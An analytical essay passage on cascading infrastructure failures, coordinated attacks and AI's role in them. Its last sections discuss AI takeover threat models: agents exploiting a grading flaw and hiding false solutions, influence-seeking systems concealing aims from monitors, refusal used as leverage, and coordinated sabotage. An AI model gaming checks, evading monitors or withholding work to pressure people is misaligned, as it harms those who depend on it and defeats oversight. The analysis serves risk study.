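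When DynamoDB came back, the management program tried to renew all the leases. There were so many that the attempts timed out before it could finish, so it added them to the queue again. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It is the same problem the pharmacy server had, on a much larger scale. The engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 a.m. they began to limit incoming work and restart some of the machines running the program, which emptied the queues. The program had recovered all its leases by 5:28 a.m., three hours after the original fault was repaired.

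The delay had created a backlog for the next system, which sends new servers their network settings. From 6:21 a.m. AWS could start servers, but many had no working connection at first. Load balancers, which divide traffic among servers, test whether each server is healthy. Some new servers alternately failed and passed this test, so the load balancers kept removing and restoring them. The extra testing overloaded the testing system, which triggered an automatic safety feature that took working capacity out of service. Engineers switched that feature off at 9:36 a.m.

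Other services failed because they relied on these. People who rang companies using Amazon Connect, a call-centre service, heard busy tones or silence. The messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025). Some customers of Redshift, a data analysis service, couldn't log in from other parts of the world because a defect made the service check their identities in Virginia.

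AWS dates the end of the main disruption to 2:20 p.m., about fourteen and a half hours after it began. The address record was wrong for only the first 2 hours and 37 minutes, so more than four fifths of the outage came after the repair. The outage looked like a common-mode failure to Signal and the call centres, but inside AWS it was a cascade. Buying from a second provider would have helped the customers, but AWS needed a way to restart its own services without overwhelming them.

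AWS knew before the 2025 outage that DynamoDB was a weak point. Its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes a failure in September 2015 that also disrupted other services in the same part of the United States. After the 2025 outage, the company switched off the faulty automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove at once, and to slow incoming work when queues grow long.

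### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up an official inquiry by 49 experts. Its briefing on the results, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), describes the blackout as Europe's worst in more than 20 years and the first to spread through rising voltage.

Voltage tends to rise when transmission lines carry little power. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, explains that this is normal on a sunny day because solar panels supply many customers locally. To hold the voltage down, power stations and other equipment absorb reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that moves back and forth without doing any work.

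Spain had too little of this control that day. Its renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, because the rules didn't require more. Some conventional power stations were supposed to adjust, but did less than required. Operators could also connect large coils called shunt reactors, but only by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58 percent of that capacity was connected. In the preceding half hour, the Spanish and French operators had dealt with two oscillations, in which power and voltage swung up and down across the grid. Their agreed countermeasures worked, but also raised the voltage.

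The collapse itself was very fast:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Plants producing 355 megawatts (MW) disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have all disconnected |
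| 12:33:29 | Total blackout |

The last time comes from the trade publication Digital Substation, which puts Spain's lost load at 25,638 MW. The first three disconnections total 2,010 MW, about 8 percent of that.

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose and triggered the protective equipment at the next plant. That equipment protects the plant from damage, but here it helped bring down the grid. Many plants had settings that didn't match the requirements or the needs of the grid. Spain also allowed its 400-kilovolt network to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little margin between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which plants disconnect.

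As in the five-line example, each loss pushed what remained closer to its limit. But the lines in Spain had too little load rather than too much. Studies of cascading outages usually follow overloaded lines, as *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) points out, so they could easily miss a collapse of this kind. Automatic equipment in both countries cut off customers, which is the standard emergency measure, but it didn't work. Cutting off customers takes still more load off the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further.

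The companies involved still disagree about who was at fault, and the inquiry did not assign liability. Red Eléctrica (2026), which operates the Spanish grid, says it had planned for the loss of any one component, as the N-1 rule requires, and then faced at least nine improper disconnections. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reports that the electricity companies' association blames Red Eléctrica for running the grid that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, the conventional kind that can help steady the voltage.

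The nine disconnections Red Eléctrica counted weren't independent, so the blackout was less unlikely than the count makes it seem. The plants were on the same grid, with rising voltage and badly chosen settings, and each disconnection made the next more likely. A rule that prepares for one failure gives little protection when several happen together. UKERC adds that Red Eléctrica had already noticed that renewable plants weren't helping to control voltage and was waiting for regulators to approve new rules.

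Spain's government ruled out a cyberattack on the grid operator within three weeks of the blackout (Spain in English's *Spanish government rules out that a cyberattack caused nationwide blackout* (2025)), although many people had suspected an attack at first. When the inquiry published its first report in October 2025, ENTSO-E's chair said that nothing in its findings had indicated a cyberattack, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. The causes ENTSO-E listed in March 2026 don't include one either. Miguel de Simón Martín, an electrical engineer, notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators* that some plant owners said they didn't log why their generators had disconnected. The known weaknesses still explain the collapse well without an attacker.

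Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report in *'Perfect storm of multiple factors' behind 2025 Iberia power blackout, experts say* that the failure also spread beyond the grid, cutting telephone and internet connections, stopping trains and closing shops. These systems were physically linked to the grid in Rinaldi's sense, and the disruption lasted as long as the blackout, about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

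The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 did not spread across Europe. A small area of south-western France lost power very briefly, and ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) reports no significant disturbance anywhere else. The lines to France disconnected automatically, which probably helped to contain the blackout. Links between grids can carry a failure, but they also sped up this recovery, because operators later reconnected lines to France and Morocco and used their power to restart the Spanish grid.

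A study in the journal *Joule* simulated billions of possible triggers for blackouts and found that Europe's grid could become more vulnerable to them as it approaches zero emissions. Spending an extra €1.1 to €2.5 billion a year on stability and transmission could reduce that risk, according to SMC España's *La transición hacia las energías limpias en Europa podría aumentar el riesgo* (2026). This would add about 2 percent to what Europe now spends on its electricity system.

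### AI as a new link

Infrastructure companies are starting to use AI models for forecasting, maintenance and advice to operators, which gives failures new routes between systems. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how advanced AI affects the security of critical infrastructure and identifies four ways AI could help a failure spread.

Operators who use the same model may all receive the same compromised update. If their systems then fail, the failures come from a shared cause rather than spreading from one system to the next.

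A failure can also spread through AI output that other systems act on. If someone tampered with the data behind an electricity demand forecast, for example, grid operators would schedule the wrong amount of generation, and protective equipment might disconnect lines in response to the imbalance. Thapa and colleagues also imagine an AI assistant that reads a falsified manual and recommends a plausible but unsafe switching operation. A tired operator accepts it, and other software reuses the same false information.

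These would be cyber links in Rinaldi's scheme. A misled model responds normally, so it wouldn't trigger most fallbacks, which start when a system stops responding. The AWS outage included a small example that didn't involve AI. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an internal system if that system failed to respond properly. During the outage, the system responded with invalid data, so the bypass didn't start and the site locked out legitimate customers for nearly three hours.

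The danger may be greater when AI agents pass work to one another. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, warn that a small early mistake can compound over many steps without the user noticing. They suggest checkpoints, where an agent may use a model's output only if it passes certain tests and must hand uncertain cases to a person. This is sensible, but their chapter sets out a research agenda and doesn't test whether checkpoints work.

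The third concern is speed. Physical failures can also spread too fast for operators to respond. In the Iberian blackout, only 32 seconds passed between the first large disconnection and the total loss of power, and operators had no time to switch on the remaining reactors. Thapa and colleagues therefore draw too strong a contrast with AI when they describe physical failures as spreading over hours. AI would change the pace much more in work where people now set the pace, such as ordering hospital supplies or moving money between banks.

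Finally, AI systems meant to protect infrastructure could amplify a disturbance by reacting to one another. Ordinary automation has already done this at the Spanish power plants and in AWS's load balancers. Automated trading did it too on 6 May 2010, when it helped to drive American share prices down steeply within minutes. Prices began to steady after an exchange's software paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds.

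There is little direct evidence for any of the four. Thapa and colleagues call the evidence on spread between systems "sparse". They classified only 23 of their 226 sources as relevant to it, compared with 157 on new abilities for attackers and defenders. One of the five works they list as representative, Rinaldi's 2001 article, predates the technology under review. They also caution that these counts measure what researchers have published, not how often such failures happen. The lack of documented cases is therefore only weak reassurance, especially as few operators could tell that a model's bad advice had started a cascade.

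AI could also create a loop like the one in Buldyrev's model. Data centres need electricity, and if grid operators came to need AI models running in those data centres to restore power after a blackout, neither the grid nor the data centres could restart without the other. Backup generators would keep the data centres running for a while. Operators could avoid the loop by ensuring they can restart the grid without the models.

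## What coordination adds to an attack

The blackout in Spain and the deletion of DynamoDB's address record were accidents. Both required several faults to coincide, and an adversary who wanted a similar result could arrange some of them. The adversary could choose the target that most people rely on, disable its backup at the same time, wait for a day when the system is already strained, and keep repair crews busy elsewhere.

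### Aiming at the hubs

Suppose 50 companies process a country's pharmacy claims. One serves half of all pharmacies and the other 49 share the rest equally. If one company fails at random, it will nearly always be a small one, and about 1 percent of pharmacies will lose service. The average loss over many such failures is 2 percent. An attacker who picks the largest company cuts off 50 percent of pharmacies. A regulator who judged the system by its record of accidents could easily think it much safer than it is.

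Albert, Jeong and Barabási, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), found the same pattern in maps of the internet and the web. These networks are roughly scale-free, meaning that most nodes have a few links and a handful have very many. When they removed nodes at random, the rest stayed connected even after heavy losses, but when they removed the most connected nodes first, the network soon broke into fragments. A later review, *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, reports that such targeted removal broke the network apart at about 3 percent of nodes for the internet and 6.7 percent for a sample of 325,729 web pages. The internet map had 6,209 nodes, so an attacker would have had to remove fewer than 200.

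The argument holds for the maps but may not hold for the equipment. In 2005 John Doyle and colleagues pointed out that a router can handle either a few very fast connections or many slow ones. The routers with the most connections therefore tend to sit at the edge of the internet, where they gather traffic from local customers, and losing one would cut off only those customers. Each node in the 2000 map also represented an organisation's entire network, which nobody can remove all at once. Hubs often have the best defences too. Cloudflare, for example, is a hub, and it absorbed the largest flood on record.

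The number of connections a system has is a poor guide to how much it matters, so an attacker has to find out which systems people depend on.

### Timing and repair crews

Suppose the load on the five-line grid from the earlier example exceeds the safe limit for 2 percent of the year, about 175 hours. A line that fails at a random moment then has a one-in-50 chance of causing a blackout, but an attacker who can disable a line at will can wait for one of those hours.

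Criminals already choose when to attack. On 2 July 2021, just before the American Independence Day weekend, a ransomware group attacked customers of the software company Kaseya. The attack affected up to 1,500 businesses when many of their technicians had gone home.

Simultaneous attacks also slow recovery, because victims must wait for the same repair teams. Suppose a region has four teams that can rebuild a hospital's computers, and each rebuild takes two days. If ten hospitals are attacked at different times of the year, each is back after two days. If all ten are attacked on the same morning, four are back after two days, another four after four days and the last two after six. Total disruption rises from 20 hospital-days to 36, even though no single attack does more damage. An attacker can also disrupt the response directly, as hackers did in Ukraine in 2015 when they flooded a power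 company's telephone lines with calls during a blackout they had caused.

Coordination also creates risks for the attacker. If a plan needs five attacks to succeed on the same day and each has an independent 70 percent chance of working, the whole plan has only a 17 percent chance. Planning for more targets also takes more people, any of whom might reveal the plan, and one early discovery can alert the other targets. A sensible attacker would prefer a plan that still does a lot of harm when half of it fails.

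### Estonia, 2007

In late April 2007 Estonia's government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn. Riots followed, and Moscow protested angrily. On 27 April, floods of traffic began to reach Estonian websites, and they continued in waves until about 18 May. The targets included parliament, ministries, political parties, news sites, internet providers and the two largest banks. People on Russian-language forums posted which sites to attack and when, while botnets supplied the heaviest traffic.

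The attacks peaked around 9 May, when Russia celebrates its victory in the Second World War. In *International Cyber Incidents* (2010), Eneken Tikk, Kadri Kaska and Liis Vihul report that online banking at Hansapank, the largest bank, was down for about an hour and a half on 9 May and two hours on 10 May. Estonians did nearly all their banking electronically, so they had few alternatives, but most payments can be delayed by two hours.

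The floods of traffic sent to Estonia were tiny by today's standards. The security company Arbor Networks measured 128 separate attacks over about two weeks, the largest at roughly 90 megabits per second, which a single home fibre connection can now send. They caused trouble because they hit many of the small country's main services at once and continued for three weeks. Defenders coped partly by blocking traffic from abroad, which kept services running for people in Estonia but cut off Estonians who were travelling.

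Estonian leaders blamed Russia, but investigators never showed that the Russian state had directed the attacks. The only person convicted was a student living in Estonia, who paid a fine for attacking the website of the prime minister's party. A loose crowd with a list of targets and a date was apparently enough to produce much of the effect, though it was not enough to produce lasting damage.

### Viasat, 2022

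The attack on the satellite company Viasat was much more precise. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that connected customers to the internet through Viasat's KA-SAT satellite. The satellite was unharmed, but Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems by the end of March. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States blamed Russia.

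Viasat later disclosed that the attackers had also flooded its network with requests, which made it harder for modems to reconnect. The attackers had planned this second part of the operation to hinder the repair.

Several thousand of the customers who lost service were in Ukraine, and tens of thousands were elsewhere in Europe. The German company Enercon lost the remote connection it used to monitor 5,800 wind turbines. The turbines kept producing electricity under their automatic controls, but reconnecting nearly all of them took until April. It seems unlikely that Russia meant to disrupt German turbines, which happened to use the same satellite service as its target.

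The military effect is disputed. In March 2022 the Ukrainian cybersecurity official Victor Zhora called the attack "a really huge loss in communications" at the start of the war, which many people took to mean that the army had been cut off. That September he explained that the army relied mainly on landlines and used satellite links as a backup. If that is right, the attackers chose their timing and supplier well but disabled only the army's backup. To cut off the army, they would have had to disable the landlines at the same time.

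### The Gulf data centres, 2026

AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, which are separate data centres, or groups of them, with their own power supplies. The zones are far enough apart that a fire or a power cut should affect only one. Customers who want protection keep copies of their systems in two or more zones. The region in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has three.

On 1 March 2026, Iranian missiles and drones hit targets in and around Dubai in retaliation for American and Israeli strikes. AWS first reported, in a statement quoted by 404 Media, that "objects" had struck one of its zones and started a fire. Firefighters then shut off both the mains power and the backup generators. Customers reported outages in a second zone the same day. Two days later, AWS confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two of its sites in the UAE and damaged a third, in Bahrain, by landing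 nearby (Fortune, 2026). According to The Stack, this was apparently the first physical attack on a data centre run by one of the largest cloud companies.

When two of AWS's three Emirati zones failed, the third kept working, but some of its services suffered because they depended on the other two, according to an AWS statement quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. The usual recovery plans assumed that a region would lose one zone at a time. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that losing two at once defeated those plans and caused outages across AWS's core services. A customer who had picked two of the three zones at random had a one-in-three chance of picking the two that failed.

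Chance alone would almost never put two of the three zones out of action at once. If each zone independently suffers an accident once a century that shuts it down for a month, two will be down together about once in 20,000 years, which is rare enough for most customers to ignore. But if someone sends drones at two zones and succeeds four times out of five against each, both go down 64 percent of the time, and the attacker can send more drones at whatever is still standing. The distance between the buildings protects them from the same fire, but not from an attacker who knows where both are.

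It is unclear whether Iran knew that the buildings backed each other up. It may have wanted to hit prominent American property, or just many sites in one country. The result for customers would have been the same, because a war can disable several buildings at once. The estimate of once in 20,000 years leaves out such shared causes.

The damage has lasted far longer than most outages caused by hacking. AWS warned at the time that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). On 15 September, more than six months later, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the Emirati zones. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, adds that damage to several zones had effectively taken the whole Bahrain region offline. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on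 AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that some customers in Bahrain also lost data permanently.

A copy outside the Gulf would have survived. AWS leaves customers to arrange and pay for such copies, and rules may bar some banks and public bodies from sending data abroad. A customer who had chosen Bahrain as the distant backup for the UAE would have followed most advice and still been unlucky.

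### Access placed in advance

A drone can reach a data centre within hours of an order, but hackers usually need to get into a system well before they can damage it. If they want to disable several systems on the day a war begins, they have to break in beforehand and stay hidden until then, which is called pre-positioning.

Volt Typhoon is the best-documented case. Microsoft named the group and described it publicly in May 2023 as a Chinese state-sponsored group targeting American critical infrastructure. In February 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint warning with allied governments. The US agencies had confirmed that the group broke into communications, energy, transport and water organisations and kept its access to some of them for at least five years.

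The agencies judged that Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt these services in a major crisis or conflict with the United States. They inferred this mainly from its choice of targets. A small water utility holds few secrets worth stealing, so spying is an unlikely reason to spend years inside one. One known victim, an electricity and water company in Littleton, Massachusetts, serves a few small towns. The intruders were in its network for more than 300 days.

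The inference is reasonable, but the same access can serve several purposes. A government might want it as a threat to deter American intervention, or as an option it never expects to use. Chinese officials have denied the accusation. The 2024 warning described no outage caused by Volt Typhoon, so there was no direct test of what the intruders could have done. Access to a utility's office computers does not by itself give control of its pumps, although the agencies reported that the group had been trying to move from one to the other.

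Staying hidden in many places at once is hard. Suppose an attacker has access to ten utilities, and each has a 5 percent chance every month of finding the intruder. The attacker has about a 54 percent chance of keeping access to any one utility for a year, but only a 0.2 percent chance of keeping access to all ten. On average the attacker will still have access to five or six, and can't choose which. A discovery at one utility will probably also lead to searches at the others, as happened after the warnings about Volt Typhoon. An attacker therefore needs to break into far more places than the plan requires, which adds to the risk of discovery.

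### Could a botnet of air conditioners black out a country?

In *BlackIoT* (2018), Saleh Soltan, Prateek Mittal and Vincent Poor of Princeton University argued that attackers could target a power grid without touching any equipment that its operators protect. They imagined a botnet of internet-connected air conditioners, water heaters and ovens that an attacker could use to change the demand for electricity suddenly across a whole country.

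In a simulation of the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008, a 1 percent rise in demand started a cascade in which 263 lines failed and 86 percent of the load lost power. Raising demand that much would take an estimated 210,000 or so air conditioners. Botnets of ordinary devices have been much larger than that, though few of those devices use much power.

Bing Huang, Alvaro Cardenas and Ross Baldick replied the following year in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*. They simulated a large North American grid with more than 5,000 connection points and included protective equipment that the earlier work had mostly left out. When demand jumped, automatic systems stopped the cascade by cutting off some customers or splitting the grid into separate parts. A blackout of the whole system proved very hard to cause.

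In the five-line grid, an increase in demand of about 5 percent would raise the load on each line from 78 units to 82, past the safe limit. Soltan and colleagues identified this danger, and Huang and colleagues point to load shedding as the answer.

The reply is the more realistic of the two studies, and it suggests that a national collapse is unlikely. But it assumes that protective equipment prevents a collapse, and in Spain and Portugal in 2025 such equipment helped to cause one. An attacker with such a botnet might therefore do little damage on a normal day but a great deal when the grid was already in trouble. Neither study shows that anyone could assemble the botnet, keep it secret and switch all its devices at the right moment.

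### The subversive trilemma

Hackers have caused few long, widespread outages, which is puzzling if coordinated attacks are so powerful. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer offers an explanation in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). A cyberattack works by subversion, meaning the attacker secretly turns a system against its owner. The attacker wants to act quickly, do a lot of harm and keep control over what happens, but Maschmeyer argues that gaining more of one usually means giving up some of the others.

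Attackers work inside systems they did not design and cannot openly inspect. To cause a serious and predictable effect, they have to learn how a particular system behaves, which takes time. If they hurry, they are more likely to make mistakes or get caught. If they try to do as much harm as possible, for instance with software that spreads by itself, they can no longer tell where the attack will spread.

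Maschmeyer tested the idea on five operations against Ukraine that researchers have linked to Russia. The NotPetya wiper is the clearest example of lost control, because it spread far beyond Ukraine and hit the Russian oil company Rosneft.

The attacks on Estonia fit as well, because the attackers moved fast and did little lasting damage. The Viasat attack is harder to fit, because its effect was large, its timing was exact, and the only obvious failure of control was the harm to customers outside Ukraine. The attackers may still have gained that intensity and control by taking longer to prepare, since nobody has published a full account of how long they spent.

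The trilemma doesn't limit an attacker who is willing to act openly. The strikes on the Gulf data centres were quick, destructive and reasonably well aimed, and they needed no access to AWS's software. Iran was already at war and had much less reason to hide. The trilemma still limits governments that want to avoid a war and criminals who want to avoid prison, because they have to work in secret.

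### What AI agents change for human attackers

Much of the trilemma comes from a shortage of skilled labour. Attackers have to find a way in, understand an unfamiliar network and correct mistakes before the owner notices, and few people can do this well. AI agents now do part of that work for very little money.

The strongest evidence on models' ability comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. Its paper *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over the most sensitive part of the network in every completed run, without human help or planted weaknesses. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

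| | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes out of twelve would not be very surprising even if the true success rate were only 80 percent. But a 20 percent failure rate would hardly matter to an attacker, who could afford to try again.

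*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the main ways the network was easier to attack than a real one. Automatic protection was running, but no security staff were watching or responding. AISI had to leave out one of the standard Windows defences for technical reasons, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services, which most companies now rely on. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the public versions would be harder to use this way.

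Some of the test's limits may have made the models look less capable than they are. AISI thought better tools, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved the results, and it did not measure how much the models could help a skilled attacker. The test shows that a model can break into a well-defended network that nobody is watching. It is still unclear how a model would do against an alert security team.

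Real products remain harder. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes tests of the model on existing software and hardware. Its success rate was 63 percent on easy challenges, 30 percent on medium ones and 39 percent on hard ones, compared with 14 to 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels may reflect what is difficult for people more than what is difficult for AI.

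Attackers are already using such tools. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. It found nothing new in the weaknesses they exploited. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. They were also noisy and so easy to detect, although the NCSC cautioned that later tools might be stealthier. It thought ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

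The FBI issued its own warning on 5 December, saying that attackers had used AI since at least October in campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement. It did not name victims or culprits (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). CISA reported that it had responded to "numerous" incidents of this kind, but did not give a number or separate attempts from successful break-ins. In the campaigns documented so far, people still chose the targets and supervised the work, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026).

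Microsoft described one of those campaigns, in which a Chinese state-aligned group's agents tried to get into the cloud systems of more than 2,250 customers. In several cases the group gained powerful access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. CrowdStrike described another, also by a group based in China, that targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malicious software at nine. That is under 5 percent, but a person working by hand could hardly have tried 200 organisations in the same period.

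Withdrawing the tools doesn't seem to help much. On 8 October, GitHub removed ARTEX, the open-source program at the centre of the FBI's warnings. The Hacker News reported that researchers later counted 8,427 publicly visible control panels for it, about 90 percent of which had first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belong to researchers and to companies testing their own defences.

AI agents therefore clearly relax the limit on speed. Whether they relax the limit on control depends largely on how easy they are to detect. In the earlier example, an attacker who had to stay hidden in ten utilities for a year had a 0.2 percent chance of keeping access to all ten. If agents could break into all ten in a single day, the attacker would have a 98 percent chance of going unnoticed at the same monthly risk of discovery. But if the agents were so easy to detect that each utility had a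 30 percent chance of catching them that day, the attacker's chance would fall to about 3 percent.

There is less evidence on intensity. An attacker with administrative control of an office network can lock its files, as criminals already do. But stopping a power station or water plant for weeks usually takes knowledge of that particular plant, and Zero Energy did not test this. The campaigns the FBI described automated the steps up to data theft, and its warning did not describe a coordinated shutdown. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient but thinks it unlikely to change their goals much, so a group that steals secrets will probably keep doing so, but from more victims.

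The number of groups that could attempt a coordinated attack may matter more than any change in existing groups' aims. Breaking into 50 organisations at about the same time used to require a large, disciplined team, usually a state or a well-organised criminal gang. If AI agents do most of the work, a few people might manage it. They would still have to work out which 50 organisations matter and whether those organisations' customers have a fallback.

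## If the AI systems people rely on acted against them

A group that wants to disable 50 organisations at once must first gain access to the systems of all 50. AI models that schedule staff, order supplies and write software at those organisations already have access, and could do a lot of harm just by stopping work or doing it badly.

The argument that this could be a disaster has four premises:

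1. AI systems do essential work.
2. Many of those systems are copies of a few models.
3. Copies act alike in unusual conditions.
4. People cannot quickly replace them.

If all four are true, AI systems could do great harm through joint refusal or sabotage, without any new weapon. The argument does not show that they would ever do this.

### Testing the premises

AI systems do a lot of work in late 2026, but less of it is essential than their sales might suggest. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026) puts Anthropic's reported annualised revenue above $65 billion and calls its Claude Code a leading tool for developers. Most of this use is for work that can wait a few days. Infrastructure companies are only starting to use AI models, and an operator who loses an AI forecast can usually use an older method. The first premise is therefore mostly a prediction.

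The second premise is closer to the truth, since a handful of companies supply the leading models. But the danger depends on how many copies can act on something important, so counting every copy overstates it. A copy that can only read medical scans, for example, can't cancel a fuel delivery.

*Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a small test of the third premise. Google DeepMind gave 71 mathematics problems to 100 agents, all running the same model under the same instruction not to cheat. In the first 57 minutes the agents correctly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic marking, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. Nine agents exploited the flaw readily and five more did so after hesitating. Another 24 refused and protested, while 62 never noticed.

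So identical copies did not act alike, probably because each had seen different messages and was at a different point in its work. But 14 agents still spoiled nearly half the results, so the argument can hold with a weaker third premise. The protesters failed because nobody was reading their reports at the time and they had no power to remove false solutions. This was a single run of a mathematics contest, so it is weak evidence of how copies would behave in a blackout.

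As with outages, a shared cause can matter more than the average rate of failure. If 1,000 agents each have an independent 1 percent chance of going wrong in some rare situation, about ten will go wrong and the rest will keep working. But if a hidden trait they share determines whether they go wrong, there is a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 will do so together.

The best reason to doubt the fourth premise is that a customer who loses one model can switch to another, as many programmers did when Fable 5 disappeared. But the replacement helps only if it doesn't go wrong in the same conditions. Dung and Mai (2025) argue similarly that layering safety techniques gives little protection if the same conditions defeat them all. Rival models' ordinary mistakes are correlated, but nobody has shown that rival models would act against their users together.

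### Christiano's scenario

The best-known version of the argument is *What failure looks like* (2019) by Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He described two failures that are slower than the usual picture, in which one powerful AI takes its makers by surprise. He thought that picture was probably wrong.

In the first, people train AI systems to pursue whatever is easy to measure. A police force, for example, might reduce reported crime by discouraging people from reporting it. People gradually lose control over what happens, and they may never all agree that something has gone wrong.

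The second failure ends in a sudden breakdown. Training tries out a vast number of behaviors and keeps those that score well. Some of these may amount to seeking influence, and they would score well too, because doing good work is a good way to gain influence. Testers who reward systems for seeming harmless would then also reward systems that only seem harmless. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. One reason for hope, he thought, was that early versions might be too clumsy to hide their aims.

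At first, influence-seeking systems would behave well because people could correct or replace any that didn't. That incentive would disappear once society could no longer recover from a correlated failure of its automated systems. Christiano expected the failure to begin during another shock, such as a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack. A few systems would fail in response, which would worsen the shock and push more systems into conditions they had not encountered in training. Frightened people would make their own mistakes. He doubted that people could withstand this without a large and probably expensive effort to reduce their dependence beforehand.

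AI systems could change their behaviour at the same time without conspiring, if each one recognised that nobody could correct it any more. Similarly, in a bank run, depositors who have never met withdraw their money in the same week because each of them sees the same news and draws the same conclusion. In that case, looking for secret messages between the AI systems would miss the danger.

Wei Dai, commenting on the post, thought that AI could go wrong in too many ways for one story to capture most of the risk. He worried that readers would remember a vivid story as the only thing to fear. One of his alternative scenarios was an economy in which AI-run companies merge until a single AI controls everything. Christiano replied that he wanted to show what could happen even without such aggravating factors.

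Carl Shulman's objection matters more for the question of dependence. He thought Christiano's wording misled readers into imagining a takeover without robot armies, because any army worth having by then would be automated and the AI systems would control it. If Shulman is right, the scenario needs more than the four premises. Stopping essential services could do terrible damage, but survivors could still switch off the data centres and rebuild. To prevent that, the AI systems would need force, or at least control over the people who have it.

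### Malfunction, refusal and attack

"Acting against people" can mean three quite different things, and they require very different abilities.

| | What it requires | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| **Correlated malfunction** | A shared flaw and an event that triggers it | Someone notices and overrides or replaces the model |
| **Refusal used as leverage** | A goal, a demand, and users who can neither wait nor switch | The users give in, or get an older model or another fallback working |
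| **Coordinated attack** | A goal, wide access, common timing, and concealment until it starts | People regain control of the systems or manage without them |

AI systems can harm the people who rely on them by malfunctioning, without any intent. Suppose 60 hospitals order supplies through the same model, which has learned to treat a tenfold price rise as a typing error. In an ordinary year, this saves money. But if a fuel shortage raises the price of generator diesel tenfold, every copy of the model rejects every hospital's diesel orders on the same morning. A manager who notices can phone the supplier, so the harm depends on how soon someone checks the orders and whether anyone at the hospital still has the supplier's number.

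If AI systems refused to work until a demand was met, their refusal would resemble the strike by computer staff that Sweden's SÅRK committee considered in 1979. The systems would be in a weaker position than those workers in one respect, because their operator could load an older version that makes no such demand. The threat would work only if loading that version took longer than users could manage without the systems. A refusal is also easy to notice, so the operator would at least know what to fix. The systems would need to share a goal that they valued more than staying in use, and nothing close to this has been documented.

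A coordinated attack would be the hardest kind to carry out, because the systems would have to pass their tests, hide their aims from monitors for months or years, and then act at roughly the same time. As with human attackers, any of them might reveal the plan. In the DeepMind experiment, 24 of the 38 agents that knew about the cheat objected to it. If every agent that learned of a plot had the same independent chance of objecting, a plot among just five agents would stay secret less than 1 percent of the time. That is encouraging, but objections help only if somebody reads them, and if a model had learned to keep quiet, all its copies might do the same.

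As with other outages, users may not know at first which of the three they are facing. Restarting the model might fix a malfunction, but it would not stop an attack if the fault lay in the model itself.

### Two routes to a state of vulnerability

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which studies AI risks, gives a more general account. Its central idea is a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has enough ability and access to cause a loss of control as soon as something sets it off. The system may already have that access or be able to get it without help.

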